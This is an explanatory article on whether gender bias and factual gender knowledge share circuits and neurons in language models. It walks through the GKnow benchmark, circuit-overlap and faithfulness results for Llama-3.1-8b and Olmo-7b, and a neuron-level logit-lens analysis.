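# Do gender bias and factual gender knowledge share internal mechanisms in language models?

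## What does it mean for gender bias and gender knowledge to share a mechanism?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "The sister said that", it gives "she" a much higher probability than "he". After "The nurse said that", it usually favours "she" too. A sister is female by definition, but a nurse can be of any gender, so the second prediction rests on an association between nursing and women. Researchers call the ability behind the first prediction gender knowledge and the tendency behind the second gender bias, and many of them would like to remove the bias and keep the knowledge. Whether anyone can do that depends partly on whether the model makes the two predictions through separate internal mechanisms or the same one.

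### Factual and stereotyped gender

The distinction comes from linguistics. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) describes lexical gender as a property of a word, whether or not the word refers to a real person. "Every son loves his parents" concerns no particular son, yet it takes "his". Social gender depends on people's expectations. On hearing "My cousin is a librarian", many English speakers infer that the cousin is a woman, although neither noun means that. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark of gendered prompts built to compare the two inside language models, calls gender factual when it is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister" or "king", and stereotyped when a word suggests it only through social association, as in "nurse" or "mechanic". A rough test is whether the opposite pronoun produces a contradiction. "My sister said that he was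 tired" is contradictory if "he" means the sister, but "The nurse said that he was tired" is not contradictory if "he" means the nurse.

A stereotype can be a good guess. For example, women made up 87.8 percent of registered nurses in the United States in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. The problem with assuming "she" after "nurse" is that the model uses a fact about a group to fill in a person's gender, which the text never gave. There is no settled view of what an unbiased model should do instead. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, want equitable probabilities for the pronouns after "The salesperson laughed because", and a high probability for "he" after "The king laughed because". Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, deliberately leave the ideal undefined.

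Stereotypes are often statistically accurate, which also gives a reason to expect bias and knowledge to share a mechanism. In the text that models learn from, both "sister" and "nurse" appear mostly near "she". Bartl and Leavy (2022) warn in *Inferring Gender* that software which infers a noun's gender from nearby pronouns may therefore label "nurse" as female in meaning. They instead counted words such as "woman" and "man" in each noun's dictionary definition. Their method agreed with human labels on 84 percent of 515 nouns from Wikipedia but still marked "nurse" as feminine. Text does contain evidence that could separate stereotype from definition, since "male nurse" is a normal phrase and "male sister" is not, but a model won't necessarily learn to use it.

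Some words are hard to divide this way, most importantly first names. Veloso and Schütze follow earlier work in counting names as factual, but concede that this can be inaccurate. A name does not mean "woman" in the way "sister" does; its link to gender comes from the people who have had it. According to *Jane, John … Leslie?* (2015), a study of historical name data, about 92 percent of American babies named Leslie were boys in 1900, and about 96 percent were girls in 2000. In 1900, "Leslie" was about as reliably male as "nurse" is female today. The names in GKnow, such as Mary and John, are presumably more lopsided, but the evidence for their gender is also who has had them.

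"Maid" causes the opposite problem. GKnow lists it as stereotyped, but Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of maid* begins with "a female servant", which would make it factual, and GKnow's own factual list includes "maidservant" and "milkmaid". The word is on the stereotyped list because GKnow takes its occupations from the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, who used 2021 US labour statistics to pick the twenty jobs with the highest share of women and the twenty with the highest share of men. The stereotyped adjectives include "feminine" and "masculine", but a model that answers "female" when asked the gender of a feminine person is hardly showing prejudice. These are three of the 102 words on the stereotyped list, so they probably have little effect on the averages.

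### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

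Attention heads and MLP blocks both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions and adding a transformed version of it to the stream. This is how information about "nurse" can reach the position of "that", where the model makes its prediction. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. The term "component" covers attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but not individual neurons.

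After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector $x$ by a stored vector $u$ for each token in its vocabulary. The product is that token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it follows that

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})} = (u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}}) \cdot x$$

The balance between "she" and "he" therefore depends on how far the final vector points along one particular direction. "Sister" and "nurse" both lead to the answer "she", so the model must move the vector along that direction in both cases, however it processes each word. Some sharing near the output is unavoidable, even in a model that keeps facts and stereotypes entirely separate until the last step.

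A model can give the same answer to two prompts but assign it a higher probability in one. When Veloso and Schütze gave Llama-3.1-8b pronoun prompts, "she" had an average probability of 0.55 after factually feminine nouns and 0.15 after stereotypically feminine subjects. The gap for "he" was much smaller (0.66 versus 0.55).

### Circuits, attribution and ablation

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can reproduce most of a behaviour. Researchers test a candidate circuit by disabling every connection outside it and measuring how much of the original performance remains. Veloso and Schütze look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80 percent of that performance.

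Trying out each part separately would take far too long in a large model, so the search usually starts from attribution, a score that estimates how much a neuron or connection contributes to a prediction. One common method for neurons is integrated gradients. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $w$ in $m$ small steps, and at each step measures how steeply the probability $P$ of the expected answer changes. The score is the average slope multiplied by $w$:

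$$\text{Attr}(w) = w \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{m}w\right)}{\partial w}$$

The method averages the slope because a neuron can have most of its effect at activations below $w$. The slope at $w$ may then be close to zero, so measuring it only there would miss that effect.

Ablation tests a part of the model directly. Researchers switch the part off and see what changes. They can set its value to zero or to its average over many prompts. Using the average removes only what varies between prompts, which is the information that could distinguish "sister" from "brother". Using zero also removes whatever the part contributes on every prompt. Veloso and Schütze note that both methods can put the network into a state that never arose in training. A drop in performance after ablation is therefore some evidence that the part mattered for the task, but the disruption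 itself may cause some of the drop.

### Three readings of "entangled"

Veloso and Schütze conclude that gender bias and factual gender are "severely entangled". That could mean at least three things:

1. Shared components. The same heads, MLP blocks or neurons contribute to both predictions.
2. Shared signal. Inside those components, both predictions depend on the same quantity, for instance on how far the residual stream points along a single female–male direction.
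3. Inseparability. No intervention on the model can change one prediction without changing the other.

Evidence that gender bias and gender knowledge share components should not be taken as evidence that they share a mechanism in other senses. Suppose, for example, that only one MLP block in a model handles gender. It adds two separate numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the residual stream, and the model's preference for "she" over "he" is $a + b$. On "sister" the block sets $a$ to 2 and $b$ to 0. On "nurse" it sets $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1. A search for components will find complete overlap, because the same block serves both words and switching it off takes both preferences to zero. But the signals are distinct, since erasing $b$ removes the preference after "nurse" and leaves the one after "sister" unchanged.

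If the block instead adds a single number $g$, equal to 2 on "sister" and 1 on "nurse", and $g$ itself is the preference, then the two predictions share a signal as well as a block, and erasing $g$ destroys both. A more selective intervention can still remove the "nurse" prediction and keep the "sister" one, either by erasing $g$ only where it is below 1.5 or by editing the block's weights so that "nurse" no longer raises $g$.

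| Invented model | Intervention | Preference for "she" after "sister" | Preference for "she" after "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals $a$ and $b$ | none | 2 | 1 |
| | switch off the block | 0 | 0 |
| | erase $b$ | 2 | 0 |
| One signal $g$ | none | 2 | 1 |
| | switch off the block | 0 | 0 |
| | erase $g$ everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| | erase $g$ only below 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

Switching off the block gives the same result in both models, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. The cutoff at 1.5 works only because the invented numbers give facts and stereotypes different strengths. If some stereotypes raised $g$ as high as "sister" does, the cutoff would miss them.

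Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing the bias signal leaves the correlation with factual gender intact if the two signals lie in perpendicular subspaces of the model's internal vectors and are statistically independent given those vectors. They add that this independence is unlikely to hold in a real model. Measurements on older models suggest that the signals are partly shared. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) trained probes, which are simple functions fitted to a model's internal vectors, on two versions of BERT and on ELECTRA. They found the bias signal in 18 to 80 of the hundreds of available dimensions, and some but not all of these also encoded factual gender.

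Inseparability is much harder to establish, because it is a claim about every possible intervention. However many attempts to separate bias from knowledge have failed, a single success would refute it. Taken literally, it is almost certainly false, since a programmer could always add a rule that makes "he" and "she" equally likely whenever the prompt contains "nurse". But that rule would do nothing for words it doesn't cover, and it would misfire when an earlier sentence had already made clear that this nurse is a woman. Limisiewicz and Mareček insist that a model has to stay consistent about a person's gender once the text has revealed it, even when the noun itself is neutral. Experiments can test the narrower claim that a particular kind of intervention, such as switching off neurons or erasing a direction, cannot separate stereotypes from facts on words it was not fitted to without badly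 damaging the model in other ways.

### Why the answer matters

Bias can do harm when a model's output influences decisions about people. Limisiewicz and Mareček give the example of software that matches CVs to job offers and steers women away from well-paid, stereotypically male work. But knowledge of gender is useful. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that a model needs it to keep using the pronouns a chatbot user has given, and to answer questions such as who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. German and Czech grammar marks gender far more often than English grammar does, so a model without this knowledge would constantly make mistakes in those languages.

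If gender bias and gender knowledge share components, switching those components off to remove the bias may also damage the knowledge, and a bias test alone would not reveal the damage. With its block switched off, either invented model has no preference between "she" and "he" after "nurse", so it scores perfectly on a test made up of such prompts. It also has no preference after "sister", but nobody will notice unless the test includes prompts like that too.

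*DiFair* (2023) is a benchmark that measures both gender knowledge and gender bias. It gives a model one score on sentences that clearly imply a gender, where the model should strongly favour matching words, and another on sentences with no gender cue, where it should favour neither gender. It then combines the two scores into one, so that a model cannot do well by treating the genders alike in every sentence. Both scores matter in practice. When Veloso and Schütze switched off neurons they had identified from stereotyped prompts, the results on bias prompts could pass for an improvement, but the models became less accurate about words like "sister".

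## Do stereotyped and factual gender predictions use the same circuits?

Researchers looked for the parts of language models that handle gender several years before anyone compared stereotypes with facts. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and then replaced "nurse" with "man". In one example, "he" was 0.14 times as likely as "she" after the first prompt and about 13 times as likely after the second. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt but set one part of the model to the value it had when the word was "man", to measure how much of the change that part could produce alone. A few parts produced most of it. In a similar test on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of all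 144. The professions had separate ratings for gender by definition ("actress") and by stereotype ("nurse"), but Vig and colleagues added the two ratings together before comparing them with the model's behaviour.

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) ran three search methods on GPT-2 small with 5,083 prompts about professions. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, mostly in the last layers. Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers, and Chintam and colleagues suspect that the different prompts explain this. They had no separate task for factual gender. Mathwin and colleagues (2023) used first names as cues to look for a circuit that predicts pronouns in the same model. Comparing stereotypes with facts requires running one method on both kinds of prompt, and Veloso and Schütze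 built GKnow for that.

### The GKnow benchmark

GKnow is a benchmark of 91,490 prompts, each pairing a cue with an answer. Both the cue and the answer can be a pronoun, a gender word such as "woman", a first name, a factual noun or a stereotyped noun. There are 20 tasks, one for each pairing of different types. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the model has to predict a pronoun from a factual noun, and in "The nurse identifies as", it has to predict a gender word from a stereotyped noun. (The term "stereotyped noun" is slightly loose, since 62 of the 102 stereotyped cues are adjectives in phrases like "the nurturing person".) To save computing time, Veloso and Schütze used a sample of 6,992 prompts, with 6,294 for finding circuits and neurons and 698 for testing.

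The main circuit analysis covers only the eight tasks whose answers are pronouns or gender words, with four types of cue for each type of answer. In the other twelve tasks, the model must produce a particular name or noun, such as "Mary" after "Her name is". The expected word's average probability never exceeded about 0.2 percent in these tasks, so a circuit for predicting it would not be very informative.

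Of the 41 pronoun templates, 11 come from Limisiewicz and colleagues ("laughed because", "said that") and 30 are tag questions ("cooks very well, doesn't"). There are four gender-word templates, and two of them are about what is usual, such as "Usually, what gender are nurses? They are typically". "Female" is a correct answer to that question in the United States. The stereotyped gender-word task therefore partly measures knowledge of statistics, which makes a high overlap with factual gender less surprising for gender words than for pronouns.

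The tasks also differ a lot in size. Five of the eight have about 440 prompts each, counting training and test prompts. The task that goes from a pronoun to a gender word has 16, judging by the percentages Veloso and Schütze publish for their sample. This small number matters because their most striking result comes from this task.

Veloso and Schütze ran all their experiments on two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8b and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-7b. Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers say that larger ones need separate study.

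### How the search for a circuit works

Disturbing each connection in turn would take too many tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and Llama-3.1-8b must have more than 1.4 million, because Veloso and Schütze report that 100,000 is under 7 percent of its total. They therefore used a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), where an "edge" is a connection. The method comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

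The method runs the model on an original prompt, such as "The nurse said that", and on a counterfactual prompt that should lead to the opposite answer, and records each component's output on both. For a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the counterfactual prompt. If this connection alone carried the counterfactual value, the input to $v$ would change by $z'_u - z_u$.

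Next, the method estimates how much that change would raise the loss $L$, a number that is low when the model does the task well. The gradient of $L$ with respect to the input of $v$ gives the rise in the loss per unit of a small change in that input. Multiplying the change by the gradient estimates how much the loss would rise if the connection were altered, without altering it. If the input moved by 3 units in some direction and the loss rose by 0.2 per unit, the estimate would be 0.6.

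An earlier version of the method took the gradient only on the original prompt, where it can be close to zero, as with neurons. EAP-IG therefore blends the two prompts and averages the gradient over several blends:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the vectors that represent the two prompts' words at the model's input. Veloso and Schütze set $m$ to 5, so they run the model on four blends of these vectors and then on the original prompt.

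The scores are only estimates, so the resulting circuit still needs a direct test. The researchers keep the highest-scoring connections, run the model on the original prompt, and give every other connection its value from the counterfactual prompt. Let $b$ be the whole model's performance on the original prompts, $b'$ its performance on the counterfactual ones, and $c$ its performance when only the circuit receives original values. Then

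$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

Suppose performance is the score of "she" minus the score of "he", and the whole model gets 3 on the original prompts and −2 on the counterfactual ones. A circuit that gets 2 has a faithfulness of $(2+2)/(3+2) = 0.8$. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because the discarded connections may include some that lowered performance.

Veloso and Schütze tested circuits made of the top 10,000 connections, then the top 20,000, and so on, and kept the smallest one that reached a faithfulness of 0.8. The method works reasonably well for gender, at least in a small model. Hanna and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small with a faithfulness above 0.8 on a task built from Vig and colleagues' prompts. However, scoring each connection by direct intervention gave better circuits at sizes up to 500 connections.

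### Two ways to compare circuits

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. If two circuits of 10,000 connections each share 6,000, they contain 14,000 distinct connections in total, so their IoU is 0.43, even though each contains 60 percent of the other. Researchers can calculate IoU for components in the same way.

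The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is the faithfulness a circuit reaches on a task it was not selected for. It can be high for circuit A on task B but low for circuit B on task A. Hanna and colleagues recommend it because moderate overlap predicted very little. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds" are "gems") had a component IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task.

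Neither measure shows what passes along a connection. Each connection in Llama carries thousands of numbers, and the faithfulness test restores all of them at once. Both invented models from the previous section would therefore get perfect scores, so circuit results can show that stereotyped and factual predictions share components, but not that they share a signal.

### How much the circuits overlap in Llama

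For pronoun answers, the stereotyped-noun and factual-noun circuits have an IoU of 0.66 for components and 0.46 for connections. The three factual circuits, found with gender words, names and factual nouns as cues, resemble each other more closely, with connection IoUs between 0.57 and 0.67. This difference is the clearest sign in the Llama results of a division between facts and stereotypes. Counting names as factual is debatable, but Llama seems to process them more like factual nouns such as "sister" than stereotyped nouns such as "nurse", since the name circuit has an IoU of 0.57 with the factual-noun circuit and 0.40 with the stereotyped-noun circuit.

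The division between stereotyped and factual circuits disappears when the answer is a gender word. The circuits for stereotyped nouns such as "nurse" and factual nouns such as "sister" have an IoU of 0.84 for components and 0.42 for connections. The factual-noun circuit overlaps much less with the other factual circuits, with an IoU of 0.16 for pronoun cues such as "she" and 0.17 for name cues such as "Mary". The pronoun and name circuits have an IoU of 0.48 with each other.

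The type of answer affects circuit overlap even more. The two stereotyped-noun circuits, one for pronouns and one for gender words, have a connection IoU of only 0.11, and the two factual-noun circuits have an IoU of 0.14. If Llama had one circuit for gender bias, the two stereotyped-noun circuits should be similar, but each is far more similar to the factual-noun circuit for the same answer type. The phrase "the gender bias circuit" is therefore misleading, at least for this model. Veloso and Schütze also report higher overlap within an answer type and leave the reason to future work.

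### Running one task's circuit on another

The table gives the faithfulness of Llama's four pronoun circuits (columns) on the four pronoun tasks (rows).

| Task: pronoun from… | Gender-word circuit | Name circuit | Factual-noun circuit | Stereotyped-noun circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender word | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| name | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| factual noun | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
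| stereotyped noun | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The stereotype circuit recovers 0.87 to 0.97 of the model's performance on the factual tasks, about as much as each task's own circuit does. The factual circuits recover only 0.55 to 0.75 of the model's performance on the stereotype task.

With gender-word answers, the stereotype circuit also works better on the other tasks than their circuits work on stereotyped nouns. It scores 1.00 with pronoun cues, 0.93 with names and 0.83 with factual nouns, while the circuits for those three tasks score 0.42, 0.49 and 0.71 on stereotyped nouns. Veloso and Schütze highlight the 1.00, but it comes from the task with 16 prompts. The 0.83 on factual nouns comes from far more data and supports nearly the same conclusion, since it is slightly higher than the 0.81 scored by the circuit selected for that task.

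Veloso and Schütze rest their claim of severe entanglement partly on these results. The connections that are enough for stereotyped words like "nurse" are also enough, or nearly enough, for factual ones like "sister", but those that are enough for "sister" work less well for "nurse". The stereotype circuit may therefore consist of the factual one plus some extra connections that handle only stereotypes. If so, those extra connections would be an obvious target for removing bias while keeping knowledge. But the stereotype circuit may also just be bigger, and a bigger circuit does better on almost everything.

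### Does the stereotype circuit contain the factual one, or is it just larger?

In Llama, the stereotyped-noun circuit for gender words recovers all of the performance on the pronoun-cue task, yet its connection IoU with the pronoun-cue circuit is only 0.08. If the two circuits were the same size, the stereotype circuit would be recovering full performance with only about 15 percent of the connections selected for the pronoun-cue task. This is possible, since a model may have several routes to the same answer, but there is a simpler explanation.

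An IoU can be low because one circuit is much larger than the other. If the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, their IoU is the smaller size divided by the larger, so an IoU of 0.08 would mean that the stereotype circuit is about 12 times as large as the pronoun-cue circuit. If the pronoun-cue circuit had 10,000 connections, the smallest size Veloso and Schütze tried, the stereotype circuit would have about 125,000, a size their search did reach.

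The circuits' scores on their own tasks also suggest that both noun circuits are large, including the factual one. When a task needs fewer than 10,000 connections, the first circuit tried will overshoot the threshold of 0.8. When a task needs 100,000 or more, each further step adds little, so the search should stop just above the threshold. For gender words, the pronoun-cue and name-cue circuits score 0.91 and 0.88, while the factual-noun and stereotyped-noun circuits score 0.81 and 0.80.

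For pronoun answers, the difference in size is probably smaller. An IoU of 0.46 means neither noun circuit can be more than about 2.2 times the size of the other. The table shows what the overlaps would imply if the stereotype circuit were the same size as the factual circuits or twice as large.

| Factual circuit (pronoun answers) | IoU with the stereotype circuit | Share inside it, if the same size | Share inside it, if it is twice as large |
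|---|---|---|---|
| Gender word | 0.44 | 61% | 92% |
| Name | 0.40 | 57% | 86% |
| Factual noun | 0.46 | 63% | 95% |

If the stereotype circuit is twice as large, it contains nearly all of each factual circuit, and the pronoun results separate facts from stereotypes mostly because the circuits differ in size. Some evidence supports this. Extra connections tend to lower a circuit's IoU with small circuits and raise its IoU with large ones. Compared with the factual-noun circuit for pronouns, the stereotype circuit has a lower IoU with the two gender-word circuits that seem to be small (0.26 and 0.28, against 0.31 and 0.32) and a higher IoU with the two that seem to be large (0.16 and 0.11, against 0.14 and 0.07). This arithmetic is approximate because Veloso and Schütze average their faithfulness curves over feminine and masculine prompts, and the overlaps may be averages too.

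The stereotype circuit probably contains most of the factual one, but one result suggests that many of its extra connections are not specific to stereotypes. Llama's factual-noun circuit for gender words was selected on words like "sister" and for a different type of answer, yet it recovers 0.82 of the performance on predicting a pronoun after a stereotyped noun. This is better than any of the factual circuits for pronouns, which reach 0.75 at most, even though its connection IoU with that task's own circuit is only 0.16. A large enough factual circuit can therefore handle stereotypes quite well. Size also seems to explain the lopsided pair in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues note that the category circuit was much larger than the others and did moderately well even on the unrelated gender bias task.

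Stereotypes may need a larger circuit partly because they involve more cues. The pronoun and gender-word tasks use only a handful of cue words, compared with 20 names, 98 factual nouns and 102 stereotyped words. In Llama, the more cues a circuit's task has, the better the circuit does on other tasks with the same answer type. For pronoun answers, the average rises from 0.70 for the gender-word circuit to 0.82 for names, 0.86 for factual nouns and 0.92 for stereotyped nouns. Veloso and Schütze offer a similar explanation for why their factual-noun circuits transfer well. But the number of cues can't explain the last increase, because the factual and stereotyped sets are almost the same size. The stereotyped cues are also weaker, especially the feminine ones, and it may take more connections to recover 80 percent of a weak preference, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

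A larger circuit doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism either. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that a circuit's size can fluctuate considerably during training even while the model carries out the same algorithm. A fairer test would compare cross-task faithfulness using circuits with the same number of connections for every task. If the factual circuits still did poorly on stereotypes, that would be much better evidence that stereotypes need some mechanism of their own.

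### The same comparison in Olmo

In Veloso and Schütze's results, the circuits for facts and stereotypes are less separate in Olmo than in Llama.

| | Llama, pronouns | Llama, gender words | Olmo, pronouns | Olmo, gender words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component IoU, stereotyped and factual nouns | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Connection IoU, stereotyped and factual nouns | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
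| Connection IoU among factual circuits | 0.57–0.67 | 0.16–0.48 | 0.39–0.46 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Stereotype circuit on factual tasks | 0.87–0.97 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |
| Factual circuits on stereotype task | 0.55–0.75 | 0.42–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.62–0.72 |

For pronoun answers, Olmo's circuits for stereotyped nouns like "nurse" and factual nouns like "sister" have a connection IoU of 0.42, which is within the range for pairs of factual circuits. By this measure, the "sister" circuit is at least as close to the "nurse" circuit as it is to the circuit for names like "Mary". For gender words, the two noun circuits are closer to each other than any two factual circuits are. The factual circuits clearly form a separate group only in Llama's pronoun results, and size may be the cause there.

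The asymmetry between the two directions also shrinks in Olmo, at least for pronouns. Factual circuits recover 0.84 to 0.91 on stereotypes, all above Veloso and Schütze's threshold for a faithful circuit. This fits the explanation based on circuit size. The lowest connection IoU between any two of Olmo's eight circuits is 0.19, so no circuit can be more than about five times as large as another. Llama's lowest is 0.07, which allows a factor of 14. For gender words, Olmo's asymmetry remains, with 0.84 to 1.00 in one direction and 0.62 to 0.72 in the other, although the stereotype circuit recovers only 0.79 on its own task.

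Stereotyped and factual predictions rely on many of the same components and connections in both models, but the shared parts differ between the models. Veloso and Schütze found that the connections common to all eight tasks mostly involve attention heads in Llama's middle layers, while in Olmo's middle layers they mostly run between MLP blocks. A method that removes bias by changing particular attention heads in one model may therefore have few relevant heads to change in the other.

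## Do they rely on the same neurons?

Circuits are a coarse measure. When Llama's circuits for "sister" and "nurse" both contain an MLP block, they share all 14,336 neurons in it, even if separate groups of neurons handle words like "sister" and words like "nurse". So Veloso and Schütze also ranked individual neurons for each task and compared the top 100. These lists are all the same length, which avoids the main problem with the circuits, that one could seem to contain another just because it was bigger.

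### How to rank neurons

The ranking uses integrated gradients, in a version for neurons that comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). As a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value $w$, here in 20 steps, the method adds up the slopes of the expected word's probability $P$. Over many small steps this recovers the total rise, so the score is close to a simple difference:

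$$\text{Attr}(w) \approx P(w)-P(0)$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the model gives "she" a probability of 0.42. With the neuron set to zero, the probability is 0.30. The average slope between those two points is about 0.06, and multiplying it by the activation gives a score of about 0.12. A neuron's score is therefore roughly how far the probability of the expected word would fall if the researchers set that neuron alone to zero.

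Dai and colleagues used the score to look for neurons in BERT that store facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. For each fact, they wrote several differently worded prompts and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them, which was meant to exclude neurons that deal with grammar or particular words. About four neurons per fact remained. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

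### How many of the top 100 neurons overlap

Veloso and Schütze found far more sharing than that between stereotyped and factual gender, provided the answer was of the same type.

| Neurons in both top-100 lists | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped and factual nouns, pronoun answers | 70 | 84 |
| Stereotyped and factual nouns, gender-word answers | 57 | 76 |
| Pronoun and gender-word answers, stereotyped nouns | 9 | 22 |
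| Pronoun and gender-word answers, factual nouns | 11 | 22 |

Of Llama's top 100 neurons for predicting a pronoun after words like "nurse", 70 are also in the top 100 for words like "sister". Only 9 are in the top 100 for predicting "female" after "nurse". Overlap therefore depends much more on the type of answer than on whether the gender is a stereotype or a fact. (Even 9 is well above chance. Llama has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 100 would almost never have any in common.)

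The neurons show the same pattern as the circuits, but more strongly. Seventy of the 130 distinct neurons are shared, an IoU of 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the connections in the corresponding circuits. The two stereotype tasks with different answer types have an IoU of 0.05, compared with 0.11 for connections. When the model has to produce a first name, the stereotyped and factual lists share 73 neurons in Llama and 72 in Olmo, but Veloso and Schütze consider these lists less reliable because the expected names have low probabilities.

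These numbers make general-purpose "gender bias neurons" unlikely, at least in Llama. Such a neuron should matter for stereotyped nouns whether the answer is "she" or "female", but at most 9 of the top 100 do. A researcher who searches with one type of answer will mostly miss the neurons that matter for the other.

Llama's pronoun list for "nurse" contains 30 neurons that are not in its list for "sister". These might be specific to stereotypes, but some may matter about equally for both tasks, because a neuron that ranks 95th for one and 105th for the other counts as unshared.

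A better test of whether stereotypes and facts use separate neurons is to look at the other factual cues. If factual gender had its own neurons, the list for "sister" should share more neurons with the list for "Mary" than the list for "nurse" does.

| Model and answer type | Other factual cue | Shared with factual nouns | Shared with stereotyped nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pronoun | gender word | 47 | 46 |
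| | name | 40 | 42 |
| Llama, gender word | pronoun | 27 | 28 |
| | name | 26 | 22 |
| Olmo, pronoun | gender word | 90 | 88 |
| | name | 83 | 76 |
| Olmo, gender word | pronoun | 52 | 50 |
| | name | 48 | 48 |

The two columns are nearly identical. The largest difference is 7 neurons, and in two of the eight rows the stereotyped nouns share more neurons. Facts seemed to form a separate group in Llama's pronoun circuits, but that division disappears when the neuron lists are the same length, which fits the suspicion that it came from the size of the circuits. It could also have come from the attention heads, which the neuron lists leave out.

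### What the shared neurons write

A neuron can be important for both "sister" and "nurse" without having anything to do with gender. To find out what some of the shared neurons do, Veloso and Schütze used a technique called the logit lens. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a$ times its fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream. Leaving aside rescaling and anything later layers do, this changes the score of a token $t$, whose stored vector is $u_t$, by

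$$a\,(v\cdot u_t)$$

Calculating $v\cdot u_t$ for every token in the vocabulary gives a ranking of words. A positive activation raises the scores of the words at the top and lowers the scores of those at the bottom.

Veloso and Schütze call a neuron interpretable if its top ten or bottom ten tokens include a pronoun, a name or a gendered noun from GKnow. They publish ten examples, seven of which matter for pronouns after both stereotyped and factual nouns. L31N8077 means neuron 8077 in layer 31, the last layer, counting from 0. The table leaves out word fragments and repeats that differ only in capitalisation.

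| Neuron | Words at the top | Words at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo L31N8077 | spokesman, handsome, Brothers | she, her, herself, woman |
| Olmo L29N6458 | her, she, hers, herself | he, his, himself |
| Olmo L28N8701 | they, he, she | his, did, everyone, our |
| Olmo L30N5440 | him, them, her | he, she |
| Llama L30N6390 | his, himself, *zijn*, *jeho* | he |
| Llama L30N13342 | him, *ihn*, *ihm* | he |
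| Llama L28N2183 | him, *ihn* | he |

Only the first two clearly separate feminine words from masculine ones. Veloso and Schütze describe L31N8077 as suppressing feminine pronouns and "woman", which it does when its activation is positive. But a neuron's activation in these models is the product of two numbers and can be negative. When it is negative, L31N8077 raises "she" and lowers "spokesman". It could therefore help the model choose "he" after "brother" and "she" after "sister".

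Neuron 6458 in layer 29 (L29N6458) is the best published candidate for a gender neuron used for both facts and stereotypes. It matters for names and factual nouns with both types of answer, and for stereotyped nouns when the answer is a pronoun.

The other five neurons seem to deal with grammar. L28N8701 promotes "they", "he" and "she", so it favours subject pronouns over words such as "his" and "our". The remaining four contrast "he" with "him" or "his", and three of them also do so in other languages, including Dutch (*zijn*, "his"), Czech (*jeho*, "his") and German (*ihn* and *ihm*, "him"). Every pronoun prompt in GKnow needs a subject pronoun, since "The nurse said that" can continue with "he" but not with "him". A neuron that promotes subject pronouns would therefore score highly after both "sister" and "nurse", even if it had no effect on whether the model predicts "she" or "he".

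The published neurons are only examples, so it is unclear how many of the 70 shared neurons in Llama are like this. But none of the three Llama neurons in the table has a feminine word among its published tokens. One possible reason is that a neuron's score can't be much larger than the probability of the expected word, and for stereotyped nouns in Llama, that probability is much higher for "he" than for "she". If the ranking averages scores over all prompts, the masculine prompts will tend to dominate the average.

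The logit lens often fails in earlier layers, where the model may represent words differently. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. This is a minor worry here, since all ten published neurons are in layers 23 to 31. The lens also misses any changes that later layers make to a neuron's output, but no later layer can alter what L31N8077 writes.

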